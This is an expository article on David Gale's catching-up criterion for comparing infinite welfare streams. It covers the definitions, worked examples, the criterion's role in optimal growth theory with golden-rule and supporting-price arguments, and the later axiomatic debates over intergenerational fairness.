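# Gale's catching-up criterion for comparing infinite futures

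## What the criterion says and how it differs from overtaking

Gale's catching-up criterion is a rule for comparing infinite streams of welfare, with one figure for each period or generation, without giving later figures less weight than earlier ones. David Gale, an American mathematician and economist, developed it in the 1960s for the theory of economic growth, to study how much a society with no last generation should save. Economists who study fairness between generations later adopted it, as did philosophers who try to rank infinite futures. The rule adds up the difference between two streams period by period. One stream is at least as good as another if, for any shortfall, however small, there is a date after which its accumulated welfare never trails the other's by that much.

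### The trouble with endless sums

Finite lists of welfare levels can be ranked by their totals, but this method fails in general for infinite streams. The streams (1, 1, 1, ...) and (2, 2, 2, ...) both sum to infinity, so comparing totals does not rank the second higher, even though it gives every generation twice as much. Any stream whose levels stay above some fixed positive number also sums to infinity. A stream such as (1, −1, 1, −1, ...) has no total, because its partial sums alternate between 1 and 0.

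Discounting removes the difficulty. If each period's welfare counts for 99 per cent of what the same welfare would have counted for one period earlier, then (1, 1, 1, ...) comes to 100 and (2, 2, 2, ...) to 200, so the second correctly ranks higher. But the value of a benefit now depends on its date. The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey illustrated this with a rate of about three quarters of one per cent a year, at which enjoyment today counts for twice as much as the same enjoyment in a hundred years and four times as much as in two hundred. At that rate, one unit of welfare now outranks three units in two hundred years. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called discounting "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination, though he also worked out what a constant discount rate would imply.

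Ramsey avoided the infinite sum by adding up shortfalls in enjoyment instead of enjoyment itself. He assumed that there is a highest rate of enjoyment the economy can reach, or at least approach without limit, which he called Bliss, and he summed the amount by which enjoyment falls short of Bliss over all time. This sum is finite for a path that reaches Bliss, or approaches it fast enough, and the best path is the one that makes the sum smallest. It follows that the rate of saving, multiplied by the marginal utility of consumption, should equal the gap between Bliss and present enjoyment. In Ramsey's illustrative figures, a family with £500 a year should spend about £200 and save £300. Its utility at £200 is 3 and Bliss is 8, so the gap is 5, which equals £300 times a marginal utility of one sixtieth. He admitted that this rate of saving is far higher than anyone would normally suggest.

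The device works because Bliss cancels out when one stream's shortfall is subtracted from another's, leaving a direct comparison of the two streams. Let Bliss be 2. The stream (1, 2, 2, 2, ...) falls short of it by a total of 1, and (0, 1, 2, 2, ...) by 3. The difference of 2 is exactly the lead in accumulated welfare that the first stream has from the second period onwards. But the calculation still needs a ceiling and streams that come close to it. With Bliss at 3, both (1, 1, 1, ...) and (2, 2, 2, ...) fall short by an infinite amount, so the original problem returns.

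In 1965, Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker separately found a way to compare growth paths without relying on the ceiling. They compared the paths' totals up to a finite date and asked which path is ahead at every sufficiently late date. Von Weizsäcker (1965) is titled *Existence of Optimal Programs of Accumulation for an Infinite Time Horizon*. Gale took up this approach in a 1967 paper on economies with many sectors. Majumdar and Peleg (1992), in *A Note on Optimal Development in a Multi-sector Nonconvex Economy*, describe that paper's main result as the existence of a "Ramsey-Weizsacker optimal programme", a name that fairly reflects its origins. Gale (1968), in *A mathematical theory of optimal economic development*, set out the definitions for mathematicians as well as economists.

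### Gale's definitions

Write x(t) for the welfare that stream x has in period t, and likewise y(t). The running difference between the two streams is

D(T) = [x(1) + ... + x(T)] − [y(1) + ... + y(T)].

D(T) is x's lead over y after T periods, and a negative value means that x is behind. For (2, 2, 2, ...) against (1, 1, 1, ...), its values are 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each D(T) is finite even when both streams have infinite totals, so the comparison doesn't require subtracting infinity from infinity.

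The whole sequence D(1), D(2), D(3), ... must now be summarised by a single value. If it converges, its limit is the natural choice, but many such sequences don't converge. The limit inferior, or lim inf, always exists, though it may be infinite. For each date, consider the greatest number that D(T) never goes below from that date on. As the date moves later, early values drop out, so this floor can only rise or stay the same, and the lim inf is the level it tends to. For example, if D(T) runs −5, −1, 1, 0, 1, 0, and then alternates between 1 and 0 for ever, the floor is −5 from the first period, −1 from the second, and 0 from the third onwards. The lim inf is therefore 0, unaffected by the negative values at the start. The corresponding upper value, the limit superior or lim sup, is the highest level that the sequence keeps returning to or approaching, which here is 1.

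In Gale's setting the streams come from plans. An economy starts with a given stock of goods, and in each period it consumes some of what it has and puts the rest into production; the consumption yields utility. Having observed that one cannot just maximise the infinite sum of utilities, since the sum may diverge, Gale gives four definitions. With D(T) as the running difference in utility between plan x and plan y, they come to this:

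- x overtakes y if there is a date from which D(T) is strictly above zero at every T.
- x catches up with y if the lim inf of D(T) is at least zero.
- A plan is optimal if it catches up with every other plan that starts from the same stock.
- A plan is strongly optimal if it overtakes every other plan that starts from the same stock.

In 1981, Tapan Mitra and Itzhak Zilcha, who credited the criterion to Gale's 1967 paper, stated it in terms of the rival's lead, requiring its lim sup to be at most zero. The condition is the same, because reversing a sequence's sign turns a lim inf of at least zero into a lim sup of at most zero.

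A plan that overtakes another also catches up with it, so a strongly optimal plan is optimal. The converse can fail because the two tests treat small gaps differently. Overtaking depends only on the sign of D(T), so even a lead of one billionth counts if it never disappears. Catching up depends on the long-run behaviour of D(T), so stream x can be behind y at every date and still catch up with it, as long as the deficit shrinks towards zero.

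Gale points out that the definitions also apply when the sums converge, as they do if future utility is suitably discounted. D(T) then tends to the total of x minus the total of y, and x catches up with y exactly when its total is at least as large. Gale's rule therefore agrees with addition on streams that have finite totals, but overtaking does not. Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, consider any stream of positive levels with a finite sum and delay it by one period, inserting a zero at the front. For example, (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) becomes (0, 1/2, 1/4, ...), and both total 1. The undelayed stream's running total is ahead at every date, by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, so it overtakes the delayed one, although someone who cares only about total welfare has no reason to rank it higher.

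Gale's "catches up with" is a weak relation, on the pattern of "at least as good as". To get "strictly better" from it one asks whether x catches up with y while y fails to catch up with x. There are then four possible outcomes for any pair:

- If D(T) tends to zero, each stream catches up with the other and they tie.
- If the lim inf is at least zero and the lim sup is above zero, x is strictly better.
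- If the lim sup is at most zero and the lim inf is below zero, y is strictly better.
- If the lim inf is below zero and the lim sup above it, neither stream catches up with the other, and the criterion leaves them unranked.

### Four pairs of streams

Simple addition could not rank (2, 2, 2, ...) against (1, 1, 1, ...), but Gale's test and overtaking both rank (2, 2, 2, ...) as better. The running difference is 1, 2, 3, ..., which grows without bound, so its lim inf is infinite.

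Gale's criterion and strict overtaking differ when good and bad periods alternate, as in (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). The running difference between the first and the second is 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., which has a lim inf of 0, so the first catches up with the second. If we subtract in the opposite order, the running difference is −1, 0, −1, 0, ..., which has a lim inf of −1, so the second does not catch up with the first. Gale's criterion therefore ranks (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) as strictly better, though later writers have disputed whether this is fair. Strict overtaking leaves the pair unranked because the first sequence's lead returns to zero every second period, so it never stays above zero from any date on, and the second sequence is never ahead.

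A small change produces a pair that neither rule can rank, (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...) and (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...). The differences in single periods are 1, −2, 2, −2, 2, ..., so the running difference is 1, −1, 1, −1, ..., with a lim inf of −1 and a lim sup of 1. The lead in total output alternates between the two streams, with each one unit ahead at every other date.

The two streams are unranked rather than tied. If they were tied, any improvement to one of them, however slight, would make it the better. But if the first period's level rises from 1 to 1.5, the running difference becomes 1.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5, ..., which still falls below zero at every second date, so the pair remains unranked. Only when the level reaches 2 does the running difference become 2, 0, 2, 0, ..., making the improved stream strictly better. Similarly, the level must fall to 0 before (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...) is strictly better.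 The criterion doesn't rank the pair when the level is strictly between 0 and 2, and economists call a ranking with such gaps incomplete.

The remaining pair, (1, 0, 0, ...) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...), separates the rules in a different way. The first stream delivers one unit at once and then nothing, while the second spreads one unit over all time. The running difference D(T) is 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., which shrinks to zero but is always positive. The streams tie by Gale's test, but the first wins under strict overtaking because it is ahead at every date. The first also wins under a later and stricter version of catching up, here called finite-time catching up, which requires D(T) to be at least zero at every T from some date on. The second stream fails this test because its deficit never reaches zero. If these were the only two streams available, both would be optimal in Gale's sense, but only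 the first would be strongly optimal.

Each rule gives a strict winner in some cases where the other does not. Gale's criterion ranks (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) strictly above (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), while overtaking gives no strict winner. Gale's criterion ties (1, 0, 0, ...) with (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...), although the first is strictly better under overtaking.

### Why the ranking is consistent

A relation that put x at or above y, and y at or above z, but did not put x at or above z, would be of little use as a ranking. Gale's relation passes this test, which logicians call transitivity, and the proof takes two lines. Write Dxy(T) for the running difference between x and y, and so on for the other pairs. Then, if x catches up with y and y catches up with z,

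Dxz(T) = Dxy(T) + Dyz(T) at every T, and so

lim inf Dxz(T) ≥ lim inf Dxy(T) + lim inf Dyz(T) ≥ 0.

The equation holds because y's total is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The inequality after it holds for the limit inferior in general. If from some date on one sequence never goes below a and another never goes below b, their sum never goes below a + b. The sum may stay well above a + b, since the two sequences can reach their low points at different dates. Every stream also catches up with itself, because D(T) is then always zero. Gale therefore defined a consistent partial ranking of infinite streams, although he introduced it for the narrower purpose of picking out a best plan. Jonsson and Voorneveld stress that, strictly speaking, the welfare rankings now in use are induced by the older optimality criteria.

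### One name for several rules

The meanings of "catching up" and "overtaking" have changed since the 1960s, and the same word can refer to different inequalities in growth theory, welfare economics and control theory. The table gives the four conditions that matter, with the names used in this report on the left.

| Name used here | Condition on D(T), the lead of x over y | Other names |
|---|---|---|
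| Catches up with (Gale) | lim inf of D(T) is at least zero | "Overtakes" in Schochetman and Smith |
| Finite-time catching up | D(T) is at least zero at every T from some date on | "Catching up" among later welfare economists; "overtaking" in Jonsson and Voorneveld |
| Overtakes | D(T) is strictly above zero at every T from some date on | "Strict overtaking" |
| Weak maximality of x (Brock) | lim sup of D(T) is at least zero against every feasible y | "Weakly overtaking" optimality in Schochetman and Smith |

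The control-theory usage comes from Schochetman and Smith (2004), in *Optimality Criteria for Deterministic Discrete Time Infinite Horizon Optimization*, who deal with problems such as production planning and equipment replacement. They minimise costs where Gale maximises utility, so their signs are reversed, but their "overtaking optimality" is otherwise the same as Gale's optimality. They add that von Weizsäcker had called it catching up. Jonsson and Voorneveld instead attribute catching up to Gale and overtaking to von Weizsäcker, and they define overtaking with the weak inequality. Their overtaking therefore ranks (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) above (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), whereas overtaking in Gale's strict sense leaves that pair unranked.

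Finite-time catching up is more demanding than Gale's version. If D(T) stays at or above zero from some date on, its lim inf is at least zero, so a stream that passes the finite-time test also passes Gale's. The converse fails when D(T) keeps dipping below zero by amounts that shrink to zero. If D(T) runs 1, −1/2, 1, −1/4, 1, −1/8, ..., x is strictly better under Gale's criterion, but the finite-time rule gives no ranking because neither stream stays level or ahead from any date on.

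Weak maximality, which William Brock introduced in 1970, is a looser standard for calling a path best. A path is weakly maximal if no rival eventually stays ahead of it by at least some fixed positive amount. Suppose that an economy can produce only two streams, (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...) and (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...). Neither is optimal in Gale's sense, since neither catches up with the other, but both are weakly maximal.

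However, the lim sup condition does not yield a ranking, because it is not transitive. Let x be (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), let y be (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) and let z be (1, 0, 1, 0, ...). The lead of x over y runs 0, −1, 0, −1, ..., and the lead of y over z runs −1, 0, −1, 0, .... Both have a lim sup of zero, so x passes against y and y passes against z. But x is z without the first generation's one unit, so it trails z by 1 at every date and fails against z.

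## What the criterion achieves in the theory of economic growth

Gale's criterion leaves many pairs of streams unranked, but a planner needs only one feasible path that catches up with all the others. Whether such a path exists depends on what the economy can produce.

### The planning problem

In Gale's simplest model there is a single good, which people can either consume or use to produce more of it, as farmers do with seed corn. An input of k in one period yields an output of f(k) in the next. Society then divides that output between consumption and new input. From a starting stock k(0), consumption in period t is

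c(t) = f(k(t−1)) − k(t), for t = 1, 2, 3, ...

The planner compares paths by their streams of utility, u(c(1)), u(c(2)) and so on.

Suppose that a stock of k produces output of 2√k, that consumption of c gives utility of √c, and that the economy starts with a stock of 1. Returns diminish, so a stock of 1 produces 2 but a stock of 4 produces only 4. An economy that keeps its stock constant at k can consume 2√k − k in every period. This is 3/4 at a stock of 1/4, 1 at a stock of 1, 3/4 at a stock of 9/4, and 0 at a stock of 4. The maximum is at a stock of 1, the golden-rule stock, where consumption and utility both equal 1 in every period.

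The golden-rule path is the best constant path by construction. Gale points out that this does not make it optimal, because a path that varies over time might do better. Perhaps society could gain by running down its stock for a while, or by saving more now and consuming more later.

### Why no path gets far ahead of the golden rule

The square of any number is at least zero, so (√z − 1)² ≥ 0 for every z. Multiplying this out gives two inequalities, one for utility and one for production:

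√c ≤ 1 + ½(c − 1) and 2√k ≤ k + 1.

The ½ in the first is the marginal utility of consumption when c = 1. It acts as a price p, the value in utility of one unit of the good. Since c(t) = 2√k(t−1) − k(t), the two inequalities together give

√c(t) − 1 ≤ ½[k(t−1) − k(t)].

The left-hand side is what the path gains on the golden rule in period t, and the right-hand side is the value of the stock it uses up. A path can therefore gain on the golden rule only by running down its stock, and it gains no more than that stock is worth at the price ½. When we add up the periods, the stocks in between cancel, and the path's running lead over the golden rule satisfies

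D(T) ≤ ½[k(0) − k(T)].

From a starting stock of 1, no path can ever be more than half a unit ahead.

The inequality becomes an equation if we keep the squares that it leaves out:

D(T) = ½[k(0) − k(T)] − L(T),

where L(T) is half the sum of (√k(t−1) − 1)² + (√c(t) − 1)² over the first T periods. L(T) is a running total of losses. It never falls, and it grows in any period in which input or consumption differs from 1.

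Starting from 1, the stock cannot rise above 4, because any input below 4 yields an output below 4. The first term of the equation therefore always lies between −1.5 and 0.5, and the long-run outcome depends on L(T). If the losses grow without limit, the path falls behind the golden rule without limit. Gale calls a path "good" if its losses converge to a finite total, which keeps it within a bounded distance of the golden rule. He proves the same division for economies with many goods, where no path is infinitely better than the golden rule but some are infinitely worse.

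A good path must approach the golden rule, because its total loss is finite only if the loss per period shrinks to zero, and this requires both the stock and consumption to tend to 1. Then ½[1 − k(T)] tends to zero, so D(T) tends to minus the total loss. That total is zero only for the path that stays at 1 throughout. Every other good path ends up behind by a fixed amount, and paths that are not good fall behind without limit. The constant path therefore overtakes every other path that starts from a stock of 1, so it is strongly optimal as well as optimal.

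A path can start ahead of another and still rank below it. If society eats the whole output of 2 in the first period, its utility is 1.41, which is 0.41 more than under the golden rule. It then has nothing to plant, so its utility is 1 less than under the golden rule in every later period. The running difference is 0.41, −0.59, −1.59 and so on.

A milder deviation leaves a small permanent deficit. Suppose society consumes 1.19 in the first period, which lowers the stock to 0.81, and then restores the stock by consuming only 0.8 in the second. Its total utility is 0.09 above that of the original path after the first period and about 0.015 below it from the second period on.

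### Starting from a smaller stock

If the economy starts with a stock of 1/4, its first output is 1, and it can reach the golden-rule stock at once only by consuming nothing. The golden rule is then not a feasible path, but it still serves as a benchmark. By the equation above, a good path falls short of this benchmark in the long run by 3/8 plus its total loss, so the best path is the one with the smallest total loss. A smallest total exists in this example because each period's loss is a continuous, nonnegative function and the possible stocks lie in a closed and bounded range.

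On this path, consumption in the first four periods is about 0.42, 0.71, 0.88 and 0.95, while the stock rises to 0.58, 0.81, 0.92 and 0.97. Total utility falls short of the golden rule's by about 0.61. An economy that invests its whole first output falls short by 1. One that keeps its stock at 1/4 consumes 0.75 for ever and falls short by 0.13 in every period. Its cumulative utility is higher than the best path's for the first four periods and lower from the fifth onwards.

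This calculation resembles Ramsey's, with golden-rule utility in place of Bliss. Bliss is a ceiling on utility, but a path may exceed golden-rule utility for a time by using up its stock. The price argument limits how much a path can gain this way, so a ceiling is no longer necessary.

The convergence of good paths to a single stock is a turnpike theorem, named by analogy with a long journey on which it is best to join the motorway early. Discounting, which gives future utility less weight, can destroy this property. Gale describes examples by W. R. Sutherland, whose doctoral dissertation was on growth with discounting. In one, people enjoy consumption and dislike work, and two different constant paths are both optimal, each from its own starting stock. In another, only one constant path is optimal, but an economy that starts from any other stock moves away from it and approaches a cycle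 of producing on even days and consuming on odd ones.

### Supporting prices

The whole argument depends on the price of ½, although nobody in the model buys or sells anything. Gale stresses that the problem contains only goods and utilities, and that he adds prices purely as a tool of analysis. He knew no other way to prove that certain kinds of optimal path exist.

A path has supporting prices, and Gale calls it competitive, if two conditions hold in every period. First, no other input would give producers a larger profit, where profit is the value of output at the next period's price minus the value of input at today's. Second, no other amount of consumption would give consumers a larger gain in utility net of cost. The golden-rule path meets both conditions at a constant price of ½, because profit, √k − ½k, is greatest at k = 1 and the consumer's net gain, √c − ½c, is greatest at c =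 1.

Over a finite number of periods, with a fixed final stock, any competitive path is optimal. The two conditions limit how much a rival path can gain in each period, and the value of the intermediate stocks cancels when we add up these limits. The converse holds if the set of possible production plans is convex and utility is concave, so that every optimal path over a finite horizon has supporting prices. Gale derives this from the Kuhn-Tucker theorem, a general result on maximising a function under constraints. With the right prices, an industry that pursues only its own profit therefore contributes to the greatest total welfare.

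When there is no last period, competitive prices do not guarantee that a path is optimal. In the worked example, the two conditions require each period's consumption to equal the previous period's consumption divided by the stock carried forward. If society starts with a stock of 1 and consumes 0.9 instead of 1, it must then consume 0.82, 0.64, 0.39, 0.18 and 0.07 over the next five periods, while its stock grows towards 4. No finite stretch of this path can be improved without changing the stock at the end of the stretch. Yet consuming 1 for ever would give more in every period, because on this path society keeps saving and never uses its larger stock to consume more.

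The mistake shows up in the price of the good, which rises with marginal utility as consumption shrinks. The value of the inputs therefore climbs from 0.58 in the first period to 3.2 in the fifth, and keeps growing without limit. On the golden-rule path it is always ½. Mitra and Zilcha generalized this contrast in their 1981 study of growth with changing technology and tastes. They showed that, under their assumptions, a path is optimal in Gale's sense exactly when it has competitive prices and the value of its inputs stays bounded.

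Gale's own existence proof covers economies with many goods. It combines the golden rule, the long-run behaviour of good paths, and prices, three elements that Majumdar and Peleg list in Gale's words from 1967. The economy has activities, such as growing wheat or making ploughs, each with fixed proportions of inputs and outputs. Limited resources such as labour restrict how intensively it can run them. Utility depends on the activities and not directly on the goods, so looking at a painting can add to welfare without using up the painting, and digging ditches can reduce welfare.

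Gale shows that if utility is strictly concave in the activities, there is a good path with competitive prices that stay bounded. He obtains it as a limit of optimal paths over longer and longer finite horizons. This path and any other good path converge to the same golden rule, so the difference between their stocks tends to zero. Because prices are bounded, the value of that difference also tends to zero, which leaves the other path with a positive loss. The competitive path therefore overtakes every other good path. It also overtakes the paths that are not good, since those fall behind without limit.

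### Economies with no best path

Gale's simplest example without an optimum has linear utility, u(c) = c, and a stock that doubles in each period. On any path with some consumption, say one unit in some period, society can save that unit instead, consume two extra units in the next period, and leave everything afterwards unchanged. The new path's total utility is one unit lower for a single period and one unit higher from then on. The same step improves the new path, and it can be repeated forever. But a society that always postpones never consumes, and every path with any consumption overtakes the path with none.

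The example is a case of a wider theorem. A technology is productive if an extra unit of input always adds more than one unit of output, however large the stock. Gale shows that in a one-good economy with a productive technology, an optimal path exists if utility is bounded but not if it has no upper bound. He credits the economist Daniel McFadden with the first proof for linear production. The theorem does not apply to the worked example, even though √c has no upper bound, because the technology there stops being productive at the golden rule. Raising the input from 1 to 4 takes three more units and adds only two to output.

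In Gale's other example, the difficulty comes from dividing a fixed cake among infinitely many generations. Utility is strictly concave, so each extra slice adds less than the one before. Suppose a generation that eats c has utility c/(1 + c). If one generation eats half the cake and the next eats a quarter, their utilities add up to 0.533. If each eats three eighths, the total is 0.545, and nobody else's share changes. Any path on which two neighbouring generations eat different amounts is therefore worse than one that evens out their shares. The only remaining path gives every generation the same share, which must be zero because there are infinitely many of them. Total utility is then also zero, the worst possible result.

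Equal division among the first N generations gives a total of N/(N + 1), which approaches 1 as N grows but never reaches it. Gale uses the cake to show that the attainable total can have an upper limit that no path reaches. Neither economy has a path that meets Brock's looser standard, weak maximality, because the improved path stays ahead by a fixed amount.

The cake example is consistent with Gale's existence theorem. Gale explains that the economy has two activities, eating cake and storing it, but utility depends only on eating, so it is not strictly concave in the two together. If people also valued stored cake, and their utility were strictly concave in the two amounts together, an optimal path would exist. In the worked example, diminishing returns in production have the same effect, since any stock other than 1 adds to the loss L(T). In the cake economy, any stock can be kept forever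 with zero consumption, so there is no single golden-rule stock for good paths to approach.

### How much of the ranking growth theory needs

Where an optimal path exists, a planner may not need all the comparisons that Gale's criterion makes. In *Utilitarianism for Infinite Utility Streams* (2007), Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra studied a much weaker ranking. It places x at or above y only if there is some date by which x's total is at least as large as y's and after which x is never lower than y in any period. This leaves (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) unranked, whereas Gale's criterion ranks the first higher. A path is maximal under the weak ranking if no feasible rival ranks strictly above it. This is normally a weak condition, because so many pairs are unranked. But Basu and Mitra's Theorem 4 establishes that in the standard one-good growth model, a maximal path overtakes every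 rival.

The worked example makes this plausible. A maximal path must have competitive prices, since otherwise society could improve some finite stretch of it and leave the rest unchanged. Once we choose consumption in the first period, the competitive conditions fix the whole path. If society starts from a stock of 1 and consumes 1.1, the conditions require it to consume 1.22 and then 1.81, but third-period output is only 1.64, so the path is impossible. If it consumes less than 1, it ends up on an over-saving path like the one above, with less consumption than the golden-rule path in every period. Only the golden-rule path is left, and it overtakes every rival. So in this model, choosing the best path does not depend on the more disputed comparisons that Gale's criterion adds.

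The argument relies on ruling out paths that save too much. A theorem of Edmund Phelps and Tjalling Koopmans does this in general for economies with diminishing returns. In *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality*, Ray states that a path is inefficient if every limit point of its stocks lies above the golden rule, meaning that another path from the same start gives at least as much consumption at every date and more at some date. Ray quotes Mitra's view that the theorem matters for optimal growth only if one takes undiscounted welfare seriously, since a discounted optimum in the standard model already settles below the golden rule.

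Without diminishing returns, the theorem can fail. Ray constructs an economy with a single golden-rule stock of 1 and an efficient path whose stock never falls below 2. On this path, society consumes nothing every second period to reach an input level at which returns are unusually high. The path is optimal for some increasing utility function and discount factor, so no other path can give at least as much consumption at every date and more at some date.

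In *Equivalence of Utilitarian Maximal and Weakly Maximal Programs* (2009), Kuntal Banerjee and Tapan Mitra allowed production functions without diminishing returns and studied when the paths that are maximal under the weak ranking are the same as Brock's weakly maximal ones. The two sets coincide if the economy satisfies what they call the Phelps-Koopmans condition, which rules out efficient paths that stay above the golden rule. They also gave an example in which the condition fails and the sets differ, so the weak ranking is not always sufficient.

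An economy with two golden-rule stocks, 1 and 2, shows how the rankings can differ. On one path, the stock falls gradually towards 2, and consumption is always above the golden-rule level by small amounts that shrink quickly. On a rival path, the stock drops to 1 at once, which provides about one extra unit of consumption, and consumption stays at the golden-rule level from then on. The weak ranking cannot place the rival higher, because the rival provides slightly less consumption in every later period. But those later deficits can total far less than the initial gain, and the running difference then stays in the rival's favour.

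## The principles behind the ranking and the disputes over them

Gale used his criterion to pick out best paths in growth models. Welfare economists later started instead from axioms, which are principles that a fair ranking of streams should satisfy, and asked which rankings satisfy them.

### Three axioms and the ranking they imply

Basu and Mitra's weak ranking, which is enough to find the best path in the standard growth model, rests on three axioms from their 2007 paper:

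- Strong Pareto: if no period is worse off and at least one is better off, the stream is better.
- Finite anonymity: swapping the welfare levels of finitely many periods leaves a stream equally good.
- Partial unit comparability: if two streams are identical from some date on and one is at least as good as the other, this remains true when we add the same amounts, period by period, to both.

Together these axioms imply that we must compare streams by adding up welfare. Take two streams that begin (3, 1) and (2, 2) and are identical afterwards. If we add 1 to the second period of each, they begin (3, 2) and (2, 3), and finite anonymity makes them equally good. By partial unit comparability, they stay equally good when we take the 1 away. A unit of welfare can therefore move between any two periods without changing a stream's value, so streams that eventually coincide rank by their totals up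 to that point. Strong Pareto extends this to streams that never coincide, as long as one of them is never lower after some date. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, explains that a ranking satisfies the three axioms exactly when it preserves every strict preference and every tie in the weak ranking.

The third axiom makes the ranking utilitarian. Lauwers compares a stream that gives 0.3 to the first 3,001 generations with one that gives 0.2 to the first 2,000. In both streams, everyone else receives 0.5. The second has the higher total, by 0.2, so the three axioms rank it higher. A rule that gives priority to the worst-off also satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity, but it ranks the first stream higher.

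### From finite horizons to infinite streams

The weak ranking cannot compare streams that keep crossing, so economists add a consistency axiom. It uses truncated streams, in which every period after T is set to zero. The three axioms rank these by the sign of D(T). The weaker form of consistency requires x to be strictly better than y if x's truncation is strictly better at every T from some date on. Adding this to the three axioms yields overtaking. The stronger form also requires x to be strictly better if, from some date on, its truncations are never worse and are better infinitely often. Adding this form yields finite-time catching up. Brock characterised overtaking with a similar condition in 1970, and Geir Asheim and Bertil Tungodden gave axioms for both rules in 2004.

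Gale's own version satisfies the first three axioms. It depends only on differences between streams, swapping finitely many levels leaves D(T) at zero from some point on, and a Pareto improvement creates a lead that never shrinks. But it violates both forms of consistency, because it ties (1, 0, 0, ...) with (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) even though the first stream's running total is always higher.

Gale's version does meet a milder condition, which Jonsson and Voorneveld call continuity: a stream whose truncations are strictly better from some date on must be at least as good. It also satisfies their total utility axiom, which says that if the period-by-period differences between two streams have a finite sum, that sum decides the ranking. Overtaking and finite-time catching up violate this axiom. No ranking that satisfies the first three axioms can combine total utility with consistency, because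 total utility requires a tie on the pair above and consistency requires a strict winner. The choice between Gale's version and the later ones therefore depends on whether a stream should rank strictly higher when its cumulative lead shrinks to zero.

### A verdict that infinitely many generations oppose

Basu and Mitra discuss the streams (0.2, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, ...) and (0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, ...). The running difference between their totals is 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, ..., so the first stream is ahead at every horizon. Gale's criterion, overtaking and finite-time catching up all rank it strictly higher. Yet the infinitely many even-numbered generations are all better off in the second stream. The weak ranking leaves the pair unranked, because under it a higher total up to some date counts only if no later generation is worse off.

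That is a demanding condition, since the odd-numbered generations are just as numerous and prefer the first stream. Lauwers also points to a separate argument for the first stream. Swapping neighbouring periods turns the second stream into (0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, ...), which is lower than the first in period 1 and equal to it in every other period. Anyone who regards this swap as neutral must therefore rank the first stream higher, by strong Pareto. But finite anonymity does not cover the swap, because it involves infinitely many periods.

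### Agreement with very slight discounting

Someone who refuses to discount might still want a verdict to survive a very small discount rate. Basu and Mitra used this as a robustness check, an idea they credited to the economist Jörgen Weibull, and found that overtaking can fail it. The following pair, in which the lead starts at 1/8 and then halves, shows how:

x = (0, 5/8, 0, 0, 0, ...) and y = (1/2, 0, 1/16, 1/32, 1/64, ...).

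The running total of x minus that of y is −1/2, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32, ..., so x overtakes y from the second period. The discount factor δ is the weight of one period's welfare relative to the period before. The discounted total of x is lower than that of y at every δ below 1. The gap is 0.030 at δ = 0.9 and 0.0025 at δ = 0.99.

The explanation is an identity that holds for all bounded streams, which Jonsson and Voorneveld use in their proofs:

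discounted total of x − discounted total of y = (1 − δ)[D(1) + δD(2) + δ²D(3) + ...].

The weights 1 − δ, (1 − δ)δ, (1 − δ)δ² and so on add up to 1, so the right-hand side is a weighted average of the running differences. As δ approaches 1, the weight shifts towards later dates. In the example, the positive values of D(T) add up to 1/4, too little to offset the initial −1/2 at any δ.

Gale's criterion avoids this failure because D(T) tends to zero, which makes the pair a tie. The discounted difference also tends to zero as δ approaches 1. If the lim inf of D(T) is strictly positive, D(T) stays above a fixed positive number from some date on. Once δ is close enough to 1, nearly all the weight falls on values of D(T) after that date, so the discounted difference is also positive and the two rankings must agree.

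There is no such guarantee when the lim inf is exactly zero. Suppose D(T) is 1 at dates 1, 2, 4, 8, ... and −1/√T at all others. Gale's criterion ranks x strictly higher, because the deficits shrink to zero while the leads of 1 keep recurring. But those leads become so rare that the discounted difference is about −0.07 at δ = 0.99 and stays negative as δ approaches 1. Jonsson and Voorneveld's results limit the disagreement, because they imply that if x catches up with y, any discounted advantage of y must shrink to zero as δ approaches 1.

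### The alternating pair

The most disputed verdict ranks (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) above (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), where the first stream's lead in the running total alternates between 1 and 0. Each stream gives one unit to every second generation, but the first starts sooner. Lauwers sees a form of impatience in such a preference. In 1997 he had proposed a stronger equity axiom, fixed-step anonymity, under which time is divided into blocks of equal length and rearranging the levels within each block must leave the stream equally good, even if this moves infinitely many of them. With blocks of two periods, one alternating stream can be rearranged into the other, so the axiom requires a tie.

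This conflicts with stationarity, an axiom from Tjalling Koopmans's work on discounting. If two streams have the same level in the first period, stationarity requires their ranking to stay the same when we remove that period. Lauwers proves the conflict with three streams. Let a be 1, 0, 1, 0, … and let c be 0, 1, 0, 1, …. Swapping the first two levels of a gives the third stream, b, which is 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ….

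Under fixed-step anonymity, all three are equally good. Both b and c begin with 0. Removing that 0 leaves (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (1, 0, 1, 0, ...). By stationarity, these must also be equally good. The second is a, which ties with c. So (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) ties with (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), although the former is better in the first period and equal in all others. This contradicts strong Pareto.

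Strong Pareto and stationarity restrict how a and c can be ranked, even without an anonymity axiom. Suppose c were at least as good as a. By strong Pareto, a is strictly better than (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), so c would be too. Both c and (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) begin with 0, and removing that 0 leaves a and c respectively. By stationarity, a would then be strictly better than c, which contradicts the assumption. A ranking that satisfies both axioms must therefore put a above c, as Gale's does, or leave the pair unranked.

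Jonsson and Voorneveld defend the first option by asking what would compensate for a delay. Let u be (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), and suppose that putting a level k in front of u gives an equally good stream. By stationarity, putting k in front twice must also give an equally good stream. But (k, k, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) differs from u only in the first two periods, where the totals are 2k and 1, so k must be 1/2, the average level of u. The stream (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) is u delayed with 0 in front instead of 1/2, so it is worse than u.

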